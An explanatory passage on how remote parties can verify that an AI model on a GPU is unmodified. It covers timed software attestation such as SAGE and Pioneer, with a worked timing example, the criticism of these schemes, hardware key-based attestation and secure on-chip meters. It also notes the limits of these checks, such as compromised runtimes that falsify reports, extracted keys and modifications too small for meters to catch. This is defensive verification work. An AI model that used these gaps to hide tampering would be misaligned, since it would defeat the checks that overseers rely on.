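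SAGE reached 99% of peak speed, which is good evidence that the GPU was busy almost all the time. This doesn't rule out a shorter calculation with the same answer, because an inefficient method can also keep a GPU fully busy.

The ban on outside help is hard to enforce on any device with an internet connection. For Pioneer, Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the device to the verifier by cable, or configuring the local network so that the device can reach only the verifier. That is feasible for a computer in a laboratory or factory, but less so for a phone or a customer's camera.

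A neural network consists of both code and data. SAGE computes a hash of the code that the GPU will run, but the weights arrive later as data. To protect them, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key after the timed check, and the verifier can use it to authenticate everything it sends. But if the verifier sends the wrong weights, the GPU will run an altered model, so the verifier still needs a trusted copy of the weights or their correct hash.

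SAGE also assumes that the GPU's driver and the software that launches programs on it have not been compromised. Ivanov and colleagues say both could be moved into the main processor's protected area, but they leave this to future work. The guarantee lasts only until the program ends, so the verifier has to repeat the check before starting another one. Repeating it every minute would occupy the GPU for about 0.8% of the time.

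Some devices, such as a car that has to react to what its cameras see, can't stop working for a check. Surminski developed RealSWATT, which his dissertation presents as the first software-based remote attestation scheme for devices with strict timing requirements.

### Example: a 100-millisecond challenge

Suppose a clean device takes 100 milliseconds to answer a challenge, and any tampering adds at least 3%. Network delay varies by 5 milliseconds, and the verifier has already subtracted the shortest possible delay. Clean replies then take 100 to 105 milliseconds. If tampering adds exactly 3%, replies from an altered device take 103 to 108 milliseconds.

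A reply that takes between 103 and 105 milliseconds could come from either device. If all delays in each device's range are equally likely, 40% of its replies fall in this overlap. A deadline of 105 milliseconds causes no false alarms, but 40% of the altered replies pass. With a deadline of 103 milliseconds, no altered reply passes, but 40% of the clean ones are late.

Several replies can show whether a device has been altered if their delays are independent. An altered device can never answer in under 103 milliseconds, while a clean one does so 60% of the time. The probability that a clean device would take 103 milliseconds or more in all ten of ten attempts is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. This calculation is wrong if a busy connection adds 3 milliseconds or more to every reply.

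A longer challenge increases the time that tampering adds, while the network delay stays the same. If g is the smallest relative slowdown from tampering and v the variation in network delay, the length T must satisfy

gT > v.

With g = 3% and v = 5 milliseconds, any challenge longer than 167 milliseconds is enough. Tampering adds at least 15 milliseconds to a 500-millisecond challenge, which is three times the network variation.

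A longer challenge does not help with uncertainty about the device's own speed, because that uncertainty grows with the length of the challenge too. If clean running time can be up to a share u above its expected value, the condition becomes

T > v / (g − u).

With u = 1%, the challenge must last more than 250 milliseconds. If u is 3% or more, no length is enough, because a slow but clean device takes as long as an altered one. The verifier would then have to fix the clock speed or measure the expected time more precisely.

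Long challenges also make it harder to rule out outside help. Ivanov and colleagues suggest a deadline so tight that the delay in reaching a remote GPU would use up all the time an attacker might gain, but that delay matters less as the calculation gets longer.

Moving the verifier next to the device avoids much of this conflict. If the device's speed is known exactly, a challenge of a little over 8 milliseconds would be long enough with the 0.25-millisecond limit from Pioneer's local network. Inside one machine, as with SAGE, there is almost no network delay, and the remaining noise comes from the GPU.

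When a service is remote, a verifier near it is a program in the provider's data center, and the customer needs a reason to trust that program. SAGE relies on Intel SGX for this, so the customer's guarantee depends on secure hardware in the main processor as well as on timing.

### Criticism of software-based attestation

Security researchers disagree about how much these schemes can guarantee. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009) examined schemes that depend on tight time limits or on a lack of free memory for malicious code, presented two general attacks, and concluded that the schemes had serious shortcomings. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2009 paper, wrote in 2012 that earlier software-based methods "lack concrete security guarantees".

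The designers of the criticized schemes dispute some of the findings. An attack that defeats one version does not show that every timed scheme must fail, since a designer may be able to correct the checksum code. But even after a correction, a defender has no way to know whether a better attack exists. Seshadri and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not prove their code was the fastest possible.

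Research continued after the disagreement, and Adrian Perrig, who co-wrote Pioneer, also co-wrote SAGE. SAGE deals with some of the old difficulties by placing the verifier next to the GPU and using almost all of the GPU's capacity. It still depends on expert knowledge of one type of chip, and a new generation of GPUs would need new checksum code and new measurements.

In timed attestation, a correct answer that arrives on time is convincing evidence that the model is unmodified if tampering must add the stated delay and the other conditions hold. Timing measurements can show that the known changes are slow, but not that all possible changes are.

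### Secure hardware

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key instead of a deadline. Nvidia burns a unique private key into every H100 GPU during production. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide by the security vendor Edgeless Systems. In general, a device with such a key hashes its software and signs the hashes together with a random challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.

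This works over any distance because a late signature is as valid as a prompt one. The verifier doesn't need to know the chip's exact speed or show that its code is the fastest, but it has to trust the manufacturer, the chip and the secrecy of the key. Ivanov and colleagues point out that attackers have extracted keys from secure hardware. A timed check doesn't depend on a key stored in the device, so they propose it as a second safeguard or for GPUs without attestation hardware.

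Cost is another limit, and an inexpensive camera may have no suitable chip. El Defrawy and colleagues considered separate security processors too expensive for simple embedded devices and proposed a cheaper design.

A hardware signature also covers only what the device measured. If the signed report covers the GPU's built-in software but not the model, it can't reveal altered weights. The report can cover the model only if trusted software computes the model's hash when loading it.

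Seshadri and colleagues contrast Pioneer with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records hashes of software as it loads. These records do not change if an attacker modifies the software afterwards, whereas Pioneer can repeat its check while the computer is in use. A hardware scheme could also repeat its check if the trusted software computed new hashes from time to time, but for a large model this would mean reading all the weights again.

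### Trustworthy meters

A compromised runtime can report normal running times or operation counts for an altered model. A meter inside the chip could prevent this by keeping its own count and signing it.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, include secure meters among the components that future AI chips might need. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They want governments or auditors to be able to verify claims about AI training, such as how much computing power a company used, without seeing its trade secrets. They do not aim to detect altered models.

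Such meters would have to resist attackers with physical access to the chip, possibly including governments. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as an open challenge, along with privacy, cost and the time needed to develop new hardware. Their proposals are not evidence that a meter can already withstand such attacks.

Detecting a modification would also require more precision than enforcing a limit on training operations. A former US rule required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a meter with an error of 0.1% would be precise enough for most decisions about that limit. But the language-model modification that Briglia and colleagues describe increases the operation count by only about 0.00003%, over 3,000 times less than the meter's error. To detect it, the chip would need an almost exact count for a fixed input.

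Even an exact, signed operation count would only show how much work the chip did. It could expose an added branch that a falsified runtime report omitted, but it would normally miss changed weights, which leave the count the same.
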